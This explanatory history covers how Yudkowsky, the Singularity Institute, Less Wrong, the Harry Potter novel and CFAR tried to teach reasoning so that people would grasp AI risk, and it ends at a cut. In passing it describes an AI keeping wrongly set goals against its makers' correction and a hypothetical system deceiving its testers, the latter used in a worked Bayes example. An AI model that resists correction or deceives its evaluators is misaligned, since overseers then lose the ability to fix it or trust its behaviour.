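# Teaching the public to reason as a way to make AI risk understood: the early projects and their results

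## Why teaching people to reason was thought necessary for explaining AI risk

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humans. One of the first organisations to work on it was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute used "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

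From about 2006, Yudkowsky, the Institute's main researcher, spent several years writing about how people form beliefs, how they weigh evidence and why they misjudge large numbers, instead of about AI. He did this because he had concluded that most people could not follow the argument for AI risk until they had learned some basic tools of reasoning, and that almost nobody taught those tools. That conclusion led to a long series of essays, and later to a novel and public workshops.

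### The argument he wanted people to follow

In an interview with the mathematician John Baez, part of a series published in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that machines may come to surpass people. He began with hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second and its signals travel at about 150 metres a second, so physics seems to allow a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one and lives through a subjective year every 31 seconds. He thought software probably mattered more than speed, and saw no reason to believe that evolution had found the best design for a general intelligence on its first attempt. His argument is about what is possible and doesn't establish how soon anyone could build such a machine.

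A capable machine also need not want what people want. In this argument, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and that skill can serve almost any goal. *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (Baez, 2011), the last part of the interview, includes Yudkowsky's example of aliens who share every human value except the dislike of boredom. They might find one peak experience and repeat it forever. He held that getting a machine's values roughly right would not be enough, because a single missing value ruins nearly everything.

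A mistake in setting an AI's goals could also be permanent, because a machine would have reason to keep the goals it had, even if its makers had set them wrongly. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. Yudkowsky admitted to Baez that he could not prove that a machine would behave this way, since the existing mathematics of decision-making failed when he applied it to a system that rewrites itself. He also guessed that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would win outright, in which case nobody would get a second try.

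### Six years of explaining it directly

The Institute began by explaining the idea and asking for help. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky posted to several mailing lists on January 1, 2000, had a section on how to find helpers, write about the subject and avoid creating opposition. At the time, he mostly wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places Yudkowsky's realisation that such a machine would not necessarily follow human morality between 2000 and 2003. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out a design for a benevolent machine, which the Institute called "Friendly AI". In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (2002), he announced a new website with a dozen short introductory articles for beginners and a page on why small donations matter.

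Few people responded. In the Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, its new executive director, Emerson (2004), thanked the donors from March and April in a list of nine entries. Their one-time gifts totaled $8,600, including $7,000 from one person, and monthly pledges added $280. The Institute also sought major donors to match a $10,000 appeal to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary, and one man had pledged the first $2,000. The team that planned to write the world's first general AI had two confirmed members. For publicity, the staff planned a website to coincide with the release of the film *I, Robot* that July, explaining why Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics would not make real machines safe.

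Yudkowsky later described one of these early appeals in *Why Our Kind Can’t Cooperate* (2009). He had written the appeal carefully and sent it to the mailing lists where most of the Institute's likely supporters were. Almost at once, people began posting their reasons for not giving. Others did give, and some sent warm private notes, but none said so on the lists, so a new donor who checked the lists the next day would have found only arguments against donating.

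### Going back to the beginning

Baez had noticed that Yudkowsky's blog seemed to be more about rationality than about AI, and asked what his goals were. Yudkowsky answered that his goals had not changed, but that after years of failing to get other people involved he had realised he had to "go back to the beginning, start over, and explain all the basics". Otherwise, he argued, saving the world through AI research could not compete for support with an imaginary Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens. People would see why the kittens were the wrong choice only if they knew about concepts such as scope insensitivity, the affect heuristic and marginal expected utility.

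He added that the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started on the basics. That may be true, but the growth by itself cannot show that the teaching worked, because other things changed at about the same time. The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched up to $100,000 of donations in a drive that ended in February 2006, before most of the essays existed, and the Institute held the first of its annual conferences that spring.

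**Scope insensitivity** is the tendency to value saving many lives hardly more than saving a few. Yudkowsky's standard example, in his essay *Scope Insensitivity*, is a study by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The number of birds differed between groups.

| Birds saved | Average offer | Offer per bird |
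|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The third group offered a tenth more than the first for a hundred times as many birds. At the first group's price per bird, it would have offered $8,000.

Yudkowsky gives two explanations. People may picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how the image makes them feel, and that feeling is the same however many birds need saving. Or they may be paying for a sense of having done their duty, in which case the amount depends on their income and temperament rather than on the birds.

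A reader of the essay reasonably objected that someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000, and may sensibly decide to contribute a fair share of whatever the problem needs. If so, people in the bird study may not have been mistaken to offer about the same amount however many birds were at stake. The objection has less force against another result in the essay, on support for a health programme for Rwandan refugees. People supported the programme far more strongly when it would save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 than when it would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000, and household budgets do not obviously explain the difference. If people respond to numbers this way, a warning that AI could kill everyone will not move them much more than a warning that it could kill thousands.

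**The affect heuristic** is the habit of judging something's risks and benefits by one's overall feeling about it. In an experiment that Yudkowsky mentions in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, people who heard about the benefits of a food preservative then rated it as less risky, though they had learned nothing about its risks. He calls this the halo effect, a closely related bias. In the same way, a listener who enjoys new technology may rate the dangers of AI lower, while one who finds thinking machines creepy will tend to rate them higher. Teaching people to overcome the bias could therefore make some of them less worried.

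**Marginal expected utility** takes a little arithmetic. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action *a* is the utility of each possible outcome *o*, multiplied by its probability, all added up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

"Marginal" means counting only the difference that one more dollar or one more worker makes.

In an invented example, a donor can fund either a project that is certain to save 100 lives or one that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing all 8 billion people by one in ten million. The second project saves an expected 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800 lives, eight times as many as the first, even though the donor's money will almost certainly make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. If thousands of people already fund work against the catastrophe, so that the same gift lowers the chance by only one in a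 billion, it saves an expected 8 lives, and the donor should choose the certain project.

Yudkowsky used both parts of this argument with Baez, who was thinking of leaving pure mathematics to work on the environment. He said that millions of people already worked on environmental problems and practically nobody worked on Friendly AI. If those numbers were reversed, he could imagine giving the next dollar to environmental work.

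### The trouble with tiny probabilities

The weak point of the calculation is the one-in-ten-million figure, because nobody measured it. If the real figure is one in a hundred million, the gift is worth 80 lives and the certain project is the better choice. The stakes also depend on who is counted. Yudkowsky counted billions of years of future civilisation as well as the living. If that means a million billion future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 1,000 lives. With stakes that large, the gift is the better choice at almost any probability above zero, and the same reasoning would support almost any story with big enough stakes.

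Yudkowsky himself had named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The victim thinks the threat is absurd but cannot call its probability exactly zero, so multiplying that probability by the number of deaths seems to favor paying. Most people take this as a sign that something is wrong with the rule.

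Yudkowsky did not think the probability of disaster from AI was tiny. He told Baez that he would be "genuinely and deeply shocked" if AI took another century, and that he was in effect planning around a date of about 2030. This only partly answers the worry about tiny probabilities, because a large chance of disaster does not give any one donor a large chance of preventing it. In the same interview, he argued that even a large probability of saving many species could hardly outweigh a tiny probability of a better long-run future. Someone who objected to that argument may still have understood the calculation.

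### The strategy as a chain

Laid end to end, the plan comes to five claims:

1. People reject the warning about AI because of gaps in their reasoning.
2. Teaching can close those gaps.
3. The teaching can reach enough people.
4. Those people will apply what they learned to AI.
5. They will then act, by giving money, changing career or supporting a policy.

The plan needs all five, and some of the best early reasons for doubt came from Yudkowsky's own essays.

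Yudkowsky attributed the rejection of AI risk to gaps in people's reasoning, but in 2009 he was also offering other explanations for the Institute's troubles. *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* blames a culture in which clever people show their cleverness by objecting and keep quiet when they agree. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, from the same month, he reports a remark by the incoming president of an organisation he does not name (the Institute got a new president that year). The organisation had had little luck telling people "This is the best thing you can do", while the X-Prize Foundation did very well with rich donors by offering them a cool thing to do. A different pitch might have fixed that problem without teaching anyone probability.

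Holden Karnofsky disputed the same claim from outside the Institute. His job at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, was to compare causes by their results. The Institute's argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps, and for a long time he thought this was because he understood the subject poorly. He stopped thinking so after many discussions with the Institute's supporters and with others who knew the issues. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that his objections "cannot be dismissed as simple 'layman's misunderstandings'", as some supporters had done. If people like Karnofsky remained unconvinced, the problem could be the argument or how the Institute had presented it, and more teaching would not fix either.

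Yudkowsky warned that a partial education in reasoning can do harm. People who learn a list of fallacies may look for them only in arguments they dislike. He recalled an experiment in which politically opinionated students who knew more about the issues were moved less by evidence against their side, because their knowledge gave them more ways to argue against it. The lessons were also very long for the general public. He told Baez that it had taken him two years of writing to "immunize people against all the usual mistakes", and that a reader would need at least a month to get through it. He thought this was unavoidable, since a single error in the reasoning could lead to an absurd conclusion.

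Yudkowsky also did not expect all his students to work on AI. "Not all the rationalists I create will be interested in my own project", he wrote in 2009, and he said that was fine. John Baez, who ended their interview with "Ably argued!", is a good example. He later discussed its effect on him in *John Baez interviews with Eliezer parts 2 and 3*, a discussion on Less Wrong, the blog that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense" and in favour of something new that would use his mathematics. Baez was a sympathetic and very able listener, and the points about scope and crowded causes had apparently persuaded him, but he still did not take up AI.

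People who agreed might still not act. Yudkowsky assumed that most potential supporters were "altruistic akrasics", his term for people who wish they could choose to do more good than they do.

### A better-informed public, or a few recruits

How much these doubts matter depends on what the teaching was for, and the people involved often ran two aims together.

One proposal was to improve the reasoning of the whole population, which Yudkowsky called raising the sanity waterline. *The Craft and the Community*, a guide to his 2009 essays on the subject, includes his question about what one could teach people, without mentioning religion, to improve their general reasoning until religion "went underwater". He imagined atheists, campaigners for legal marijuana and the Institute sharing the work, since each cause needed supporters who reasoned a little better than usual.

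The other, older aim was to find a handful of exceptional people. According to Rice's timeline, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003 that the Institute needed bright programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. The emphasis was much the same eight years later, when GiveWell (2011) interviewed the Institute's staff. They listed "evangelism" among their activities and described it as getting more people interested, as groundwork for a future Friendly AI team.

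In those early years, Yudkowsky expected little of the public. In 2003, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was arguing with the Institute about how to make AI safe, and drafted a regulation to do so. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that voters lacked the humility to survive the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. In *SIAI critique*, Hibbard accuses the Institute of contempt for democracy, based on contempt for the general public.

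The same result can count as a success at recruiting people but a failure at changing public opinion. Suppose 100,000 people start reading the essays, a tenth of them absorb the lessons, a tenth of those apply them to AI, and a tenth of those do something about it, which leaves 100 people. A hundred capable recruits would be a major success for an institute whose development team had two members in 2004, but the change in public opinion would be too small to detect.

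The aims also call for different writing. Long, demanding essays help pick out unusually determined readers but put off nearly everybody else. In 2011 Yudkowsky still hoped to reach the wider audience too. He told Baez that he would rewrite all of the material as a popular book, with a middle section of practical advice for people who did not want to do multiplication and division. After that, he would go back to working on the mathematics of self-improving AI.

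## The Less Wrong essays and the Harry Potter novel

The material that Yudkowsky hoped to turn into a popular book began as blog posts. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a new group blog about the ways human judgement goes wrong. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for about two years and arranged many of his posts into series that readers call the Sequences. In early March 2009 he used them to start a community blog, Less Wrong, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). An edited collection of the posts came out in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

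Less Wrong opened with a temporary ban on its founder's main subject, AI. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, Yudkowsky barred discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009, and members began calling his employer "The Institute that Must Not be Named". He thought AI had crowded out rationality on the old blog over the previous couple of months. The ban made sense if he wanted to attract people who cared about reasoning and let them come to AI later, but it also meant that someone could join, learn a good deal and never get to AI.

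### From evidence to AI

The essays build up to AI gradually, starting with the question of what counts as evidence. For Yudkowsky, a fact supports a belief only if the fact would be less likely were the belief false. If a friend praises every place she eats, her praise for a restaurant is no evidence that it is good.

Bayes' theorem expresses this idea as arithmetic. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem*, first written before the blog existed, teaches it with a medical problem. One percent of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

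Most doctors answer 70% to 80%. To get the right answer, imagine 10,000 women:

- 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive.
- 9,900 do not have cancer, and about 950 of them test positive.
- So 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of those have cancer.

The answer is 80 ÷ 1,030, or about 7.8%. In symbols, with *C* for cancer and + for a positive test:

$$P(C \mid +) = \frac{P(+ \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(+ \mid C)\,P(C) + P(+ \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.096 \times 0.99} \approx 0.078$$

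The doctors go wrong by forgetting how rare the disease is. The 1% is the **prior probability**, the chance of cancer before anyone sees the test result. A positive result raises that figure but doesn't replace it. The size of the increase depends on the **likelihood ratio**, which is how much more often the test comes back positive for women with cancer than for women without it. Here the ratio is 80 ÷ 9.6, or about 8.3. If only one woman in a million had the disease, a positive result on a test about this good would raise a woman's chance of having it to roughly one in 100,000, and she could reasonably stop worrying.

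Only about 15% of doctors solve the problem when it is stated in percentages. When researchers stated it in terms of 10,000 women, as above, 46% got it right. The new wording roughly tripled the share of correct answers without teaching the doctors anything, which is awkward for a plan built on education, though more than half still got it wrong.

### Why the theorem settles less about AI

Researchers could find each number in the mammogram problem by counting how many women in some group have cancer, how many of those test positive, and how many healthy women test positive. Yudkowsky insists in his essay that a prior can be right or wrong like any other claim. If someone thinks 920 women in 10,000 have cancer and the true number is 100, the prior is wrong.

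No data exist on how often civilisations survive building advanced AI, so both the prior and the likelihood ratio have to come from judgement. Suppose researchers catch an AI system deceiving its testers, and two people want to know how much more to worry about AI risk. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe was to begin with, and about how strongly the discovery points to one, since the system might have deceived its testers even in a world where engineers go on to fix the problem. The table gives each person's new probability of catastrophe, using invented inputs.

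| Probability before the discovery | If the discovery is 8.3 times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe | If it is 1.5 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 78% | 39% |

All four answers follow the theorem correctly, and they range from a risk that many people would ignore to one that would justify drastic measures. The theorem doesn't supply the two people's starting estimates, but they can use it to see which numbers they disagree about. Under the theorem, anyone who thinks the discovery makes catastrophe more likely must also raise their estimate at least a little.

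Someone can master the essay without taking a view on AI, and it did find readers with other interests. *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, recommended it as "extraordinary" and gave readers the mammogram puzzle to solve.

### Arguing backwards from a conclusion

The arithmetic also doesn't help people who have already made up their minds. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two sealed boxes, one containing a diamond. A "clever arguer", hired to promote box B, first writes at the foot of a page that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign in its favour, such as a blue stamp, and leaves out the signs that favour box A. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes, works out the probabilities, and only then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

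The arguer wrote his conclusion because somebody paid him to, and he would have written it wherever the diamond was. The arguments he adds above it can't make it more reliable, even if they are excellent. Yudkowsky wanted readers to notice when they were arguing this way in their own heads, where no one pays them and the motive is harder to see.

The follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, looks at the problem from the buyer's position. Suppose the law forbids the arguer to say anything false but lets him leave things out. If the buyer takes each true statement at face value, the arguer could convince him of almost anything with a long enough list of hand-picked facts. So the buyer has to consider what the arguer would have mentioned if he could. If ten signs might have pointed to box B and the arguer mentions only one, his silence about the other nine is evidence against box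 B.

This is good advice for anyone listening to an argument about AI, including Yudkowsky's. He worked for an institute that depended on donations to address the danger he described. A careful reader would allow for that, and would do the same when people who make money by building AI offer reassurance.

### Long explanations and strange minds

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion a speaker wants to explain. Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2007 and gave an evolutionary explanation. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, everybody knew much the same things, so almost any claim took only a step or two to explain, and someone who said something bizarre without obvious support was probably lying or a fool. People still expect explanations to be about that short. A specialist who announces a conclusion ten steps away therefore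 seems mad to the listener and decides that the listener is slow.

The story about prehistory is speculative, but the advice doesn't depend on it. He told explainers to start from something the listener already believes and proceed one step at a time, which is more or less how the Sequences work. But supporters can use this idea to excuse any failure to persuade, because they can always tell an unconvinced critic that he hasn't followed enough of the steps. Holden Karnofsky had complained of something close to this after years of discussion with the Institute's supporters.

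In essays from 2008 on the range of possible minds, Yudkowsky tried to break the habit of assuming that a clever enough machine would see for itself that killing people is wrong. He asked readers to picture a space of all possible minds, with humanity inside one tiny dot because all human brains are built to the same basic plan. The minds that could be described in a trillion bits of computer code alone number up to 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup>. That gives the claim that *all* of them would be kind that many chances to be false, and the claim that *at least one* would be indifferent to human life just as many chances to be true.

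I think it is easy to read too much into this part of the case. The minds that could exist need to be distinguished from the minds anyone will build, because engineers do not pick at random from the space of possible minds.

Whether AI developers build a dangerous mind depends on which part of the space of possible minds their methods lead to. Yudkowsky was not discussing systems trained on large amounts of human writing, which may end up closer to human minds than he expected, or may only sound as if they are.

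"Value is Fragile" argues that a machine with almost the right values could still ruin the future, an argument Yudkowsky later repeated to John Baez. The essay appeared on January 29, 2009, according to the archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading Less Wrong. The next day he began posting *Three Worlds Collide*, an eight-part story about humans who meet two alien species with values very unlike their own.

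### Raising the sanity waterline

Yudkowsky finished the run of daily posts with *The Craft and the Community*, a series about the teaching project, while the ban on discussing AI was still in force. "Raising the Sanity Waterline", from March 12, 2009, compares religion to a dead canary in a coal mine. Removing the bird does not clear the gas, and if religious belief vanished overnight, people would still have the habits of thought that had let it flourish. He therefore taught general reasoning skills instead of attacking religion directly. By the same logic, persuading people to worry about AI would achieve little if they still reasoned badly, because the next persuasive speaker could talk them out of it.

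Much of the rest of the series is about how such a project could go wrong. "Schools Proliferating Without Evidence" uses the example of psychotherapy, which split into many rival schools at a time when hardly anyone tested whether the treatments worked. A therapist could become famous by founding a school and attracting students, whether or not patients got better. Another of Yudkowsky's essays borrows from the philosopher Gillian Russell's writing on martial arts. Martial arts students seldom find out whether a technique would work in a real fight, so they trust the teacher, the old masters and the years they have already put in. A school of rationality could easily develop the same problem, because its students rarely find out which of their decisions the training improved.

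His answer was measurement, and he described three kinds of test:

- **Reputational:** a teacher or school takes on a hard problem in the real world, such as running a hedge fund. Success is impressive, but nobody can say exactly what caused it.
- **Experimental:** researchers give the same test, such as a well-checked survey, to a hundred students and find out which methods work.
- **Organisational:** an institution tests individuals who have strong reasons to cheat, as an employer might, so the test has to be hard to game.

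He also had a theoretical reason for warning that a partial education can do harm. The mathematics of probability describes a perfect reasoner, but no theorem guarantees that each step from ordinary thinking towards that ideal is an improvement. For example, people who learn about a bias sometimes overcorrect for it. He thought large gains were possible, but only after a lot of progress.

One essay, "Mandatory Secret Identities", argued that students should eventually test their skills outside the training hall, and that the best of them should not mainly aim to open training halls of their own. Readers disliked it, and the editors left it out of the 2015 book. But the book's introduction to the series includes the questions of whether anyone can teach rationality and how teachers could be sure they were seeing a real effect.

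The essays seem never to have had an experimental test of the kind Yudkowsky described. Someone could have given them to half of a group of volunteers and compared the two halves' judgement a year later. In the last post of the series, Yudkowsky listed teaching, training and verification among the things he was leaving to others. He later wished he had written more about how to practise the skills and less about the theory.

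### Who read the essays, and who stayed unconvinced

Less Wrong ran a series of surveys of its users, which drew 1,636 responses in 2013, 3,060 in 2016 and 558 in 2023. In 2016, 21.7% of respondents called themselves effective altruists. In 2023, three quarters of respondents were cisgender men, about half lived in the United States, 67% were atheists, and most were between 25 and 35 and had a degree. Many worked in computing or engineering.

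These figures cover only people who liked the site enough to fill in a long questionnaire, so they show what sort of reader stayed but not how many people read the essays or gave up on them. The results are encouraging for an institute looking for programmers and mathematicians. But the respondents are a very narrow sample of the public whose reasoning Yudkowsky hoped to improve, and they had probably enjoyed arguments about evidence before they found the site.

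Not everyone who followed the reasoning accepted the conclusion about AI. Hanson had shared a blog with Yudkowsky for two years and knew the material on bias thoroughly. In late 2008 they argued about whether an AI could improve its own abilities so quickly that it left everybody else behind. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many competing groups, as most economic growth has, so that no single machine would get far ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection of the exchange, which includes a second debate from 2011 and other additions, is more than 700 pages long. Since they argued at such length, their disagreement is hard to attribute to a lack of training in probability.

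The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also debated Yudkowsky on video. In the comments under his blog post about the debate, *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson wrote that he found the questions "pretty important". But he said the case for working on them depended on believing both that the singularity was near and that people could now affect it in predictable ways. Someone could doubt either of those without being confused about scope or evidence.

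Others judged Yudkowsky by the standards of reasoning he taught. The writer Topher Hallquist accused the Less Wrong community of being "against scientific rationality", mostly on the grounds that Yudkowsky held false or overconfident beliefs. Scott Alexander, one of the site's best-known contributors, replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* that it was partly fair to judge the community by its very influential founder, but that people don't usually condemn an organisation today for everything its founder believed.

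Yudkowsky's live audiences could be harder to win over. At the Institute's 2009 conference in New York, he gave a talk on biases and giant risks that covered the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable as it gains details, although every added detail makes the whole story less probable. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought the example was ridiculous, because "plausible does not mean probable". The fallacy is also an odd one to teach before an argument about AI, since that argument has many steps of its own. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole chain is about 33% likely. A defender could reply that there are many separate routes to disaster and only one of them has to happen. A listener can't tell which description fits just from learning about the fallacy.

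### Why write a novel

Yudkowsky had been thinking about fiction as a teaching tool since at least the start of 2009. After *Three Worlds Collide*, an anonymous reader said the story had made him agree with Yudkowsky more, which seemed like a sign of manipulation. Hanson similarly worried that a good writer can change people's moral beliefs by choosing which dilemmas they meet and in what order. He preferred academic philosophy, where "sneaky persuasion" is harder.

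Yudkowsky answered them both in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*. He wrote that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. As an example, he gave a scene from an earlier story in which a teacher fires questions at a student, and the right answer to each is "Less than a second". The teacher then asks how long it takes to change your mind when a new argument shows that your theory is wrong. The student gives the same answer, and the teacher shouts at the student for following the pattern. A reader who has fallen into the same pattern learns something about stopping to think that a sentence of advice would not teach.

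Yudkowsky also thought that abstract arguments are easier to abuse than stories. Anyone can write that slavery is good for the slave, but it is much harder to write a believable story in which it is. That difficulty may protect readers when the subject is slavery, because they already know a lot about what people want. It protects them less when the subject is a future no one has seen, as he admitted. A story has to pick one future, even if an honest writer would be uncertain, and readers may remember it as though it had happened. He therefore had mixed feelings about publishing longer fiction about the future.

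In *Rationalist Fiction*, from that March, Yudkowsky criticized the usual clever heroes for reasoning in ways readers can't imitate. Sherlock Holmes, for example, finds exactly the right clue and draws a long chain of correct conclusions from it. Yudkowsky wanted characters whose methods people could copy.

### What *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* teaches

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the long novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free online, chapter by chapter, from 2010 to 2015. It is set in the past, at a school for wizards, so he did not have to predict the future. In this version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry treats magic as something to investigate. Several scenes convey ideas from the essays that matter to the argument about AI, though the plot is about other things.

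Early in the novel, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and lets her test other sets of three. She tries sets that fit the rule she has in mind, gets a yes each time, and becomes sure of a wrong answer. The rule is just that the numbers go up. She needed to try a set that she expected to fail. An AI developer who tests a system only where it ought to behave well makes the same mistake.

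In a later scene Harry tries to use time travel to break a large number into its two prime factors. He plans to receive a note from his future self with a possible answer, check it, and send back a different one if it is wrong, so that only the right answer should leave a consistent history. The note that arrives reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME". He is so frightened that he copies it out and sends it back, which also makes the history consistent. Harry had set up a powerful search for a consistent history, and it found one he hadn't thought of. This is close to Yudkowsky's central fear about giving goals to a machine.

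Two more direct references appear near the end. The magic mirror from the original books shows people their "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, which he proposed as the aim for a Friendly AI. The villain also makes Harry swear a magical vow not to risk destroying the world, which binds him even when he feels certain that he is right. Readers who know the AI argument will recognise the vow as a restraint on a powerful mind that may be wrong about itself, though others can enjoy it simply as part of the plot.

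That freedom makes the novel more entertaining but less useful as a lesson about AI. A Less Wrong member who started the discussion *Rationalist fiction brainstorming funtimes* noticed another limit. Most of the moments people remembered and copied were about biases to avoid, and fewer showed good thinking that a reader could imitate.

The novel reached a far bigger audience than the Institute had ever had. By 2019 it had hundreds of thousands of readers and more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on the largest fan fiction site. Many readers went on to the essays. In the 2013 survey of Less Wrong, a quarter of respondents, about 400 people, had found the site through the novel. That was a lot for a small community, but a very small share of the novel's readers.

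### Free copies for olympiad winners

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), a charitable fund for projects that might improve the distant future, recommended a $28,000 grant to Mikhail Yagudin to give printed copies of the novel to medalists at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. About 650 students would get a copy, at a cost of roughly $43 each.

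Oliver Habryka, who wrote the case for the grant, said that a substantial number of the leading people in his community, including some of the fund's grantmakers, had joined because of the novel. He thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well, because readers see characters form a guess, make a prediction and drop the guess when the prediction fails. The story also gives enough clues for readers to work out its mysteries in advance, and many did. He argued that Olympiad medalists were very able and still young enough to change their plans. He wrote that the weakest part of the case was that he did not know Yagudin or have a strong recommendation for his team.

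The recommendation started a long argument on the EA Forum. One critic said that a movement devoted to evidence had no evidence for this recommendation. The critic argued that students could be introduced to effective altruism with cheaper books on the subject and a free talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. Medalists at a mathematics olympiad also seemed to need lessons in reasoning less than almost anybody. Terzic added that the fund could have handed out material about AI for less than the price of a 2,000-page novel, and that the gift might damage the fund's reputation.

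Habryka replied that he wanted the students to think better and to think about the long-term future. He was not trying to recruit them, and he thought it would be wrong to press teenagers to join a movement. The competitions' organisers had read the novel and were glad to offer it as a prize, but they would not have offered a book that looked like advocacy. He was also confident that olympiad students lacked some of the skills in the novel, because he had taken part in events that tried to teach those skills. If a few exceptional people produce most of the progress in a field, improving their judgement even slightly could matter a great deal.

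The point about the organisers is good, since the real choice was between this book and no book. The reply about recruitment is less convincing, because Habryka's first evidence for the novel was how many people it had brought into the community. That evidence was weak anyway, because asking people who joined whether they loved the book doesn't show how the book affected the far larger number who read it and did not join. The fund could have learned more by giving copies to a random half of the medalists and asking all of them a few years later what they were working on.

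The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, could not finish its checks before the organisers needed the money, so a private donor paid instead. The pandemic then kept the 2020 contestants from travelling to Saint Petersburg.

A separate and much larger effort had started in Russia, where Samin ran a crowdfunding campaign that printed 21,000 three-volume copies of the novel. Most went to people who had paid for them, and over 2,000 went to libraries. From December 2022, his group also sent copies to winners of Russian and international olympiads who asked for one, sometimes along with books on AI risk. Samin (2025) reported in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that about 1,500 students and former students had received the novel by January 2025, including more than 60 medalists from the international olympiads in mathematics and computing.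 He had their contact details but no time to write to them. The only follow-up so far had been an email about a fellowship to some of the younger recipients, and a couple of them had become fellows.

Two former mathematics medalists replied to his post. One had come to AI safety partly through reading the novel ten years earlier and thought the plan very reasonable. The other doubted that olympiad medalists were an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the book to people who might work on AI safety.

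## The public rationality workshops and what was measured

Yudkowsky later admitted that his essays gave readers little to practise. In 2011 the Singularity Institute began teaching reasoning skills in person. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered that year to find a way to overcome people's confused or dismissive reactions to AI risk. The first attempts were a week-long "minicamp" in late spring and a boot camp that ran for much of the summer. In July 2011 organisers also registered a nonprofit called the Feynman Foundation, in case the teaching needed a separate organisation. A year later they renamed it the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

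Salamon founded CFAR with the blogger and podcaster Julia Galef, the mathematician Andrew Critch, and Michael Smith, who had a doctorate in mathematics education. The Institute provided the first funding and shared its Berkeley office with CFAR.

### Four days in a shared house

CFAR's main product was a workshop of about four days. It cost $3,900. Participants lived on site, usually in shared bedrooms, took classes and did exercises in pairs, and talked over meals and late into the evening. In a 2016 New York Times Magazine article quoted in Isegoria's *The Happiness Code*, Jennifer Kahn compared the format to a cramming session in a college dormitory. Facebook hired CFAR to teach a workshop. The Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to start projects instead of going to college, invited CFAR to teach at its annual meeting.

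Most workshops had 25 to 32 participants. CFAR held seven of its main workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014. Between 2012 and 2020, it ran about sixty events of four days or longer, including retreats for special groups, and about 1,900 guests attended. Participants in 2014 and early 2015 were 27 years old on average, and the oldest in CFAR's survey was 43.

People had to apply, and CFAR turned some away. It offered reduced fees to applicants who wanted to do good in the world and favoured those who seemed likely to teach others. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, paid for some mathematics and science students to attend. Anyone who decided afterwards that the workshop was not worth the money could ask for a refund.

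In CFAR's fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, Salamon wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time. She had thought the guests most worth her attention were those who might do good AI safety work, followed by those likely to donate, organise other alumni or spread the community's culture. She had been too tired to take much interest in people with other skills.

### Three of the techniques

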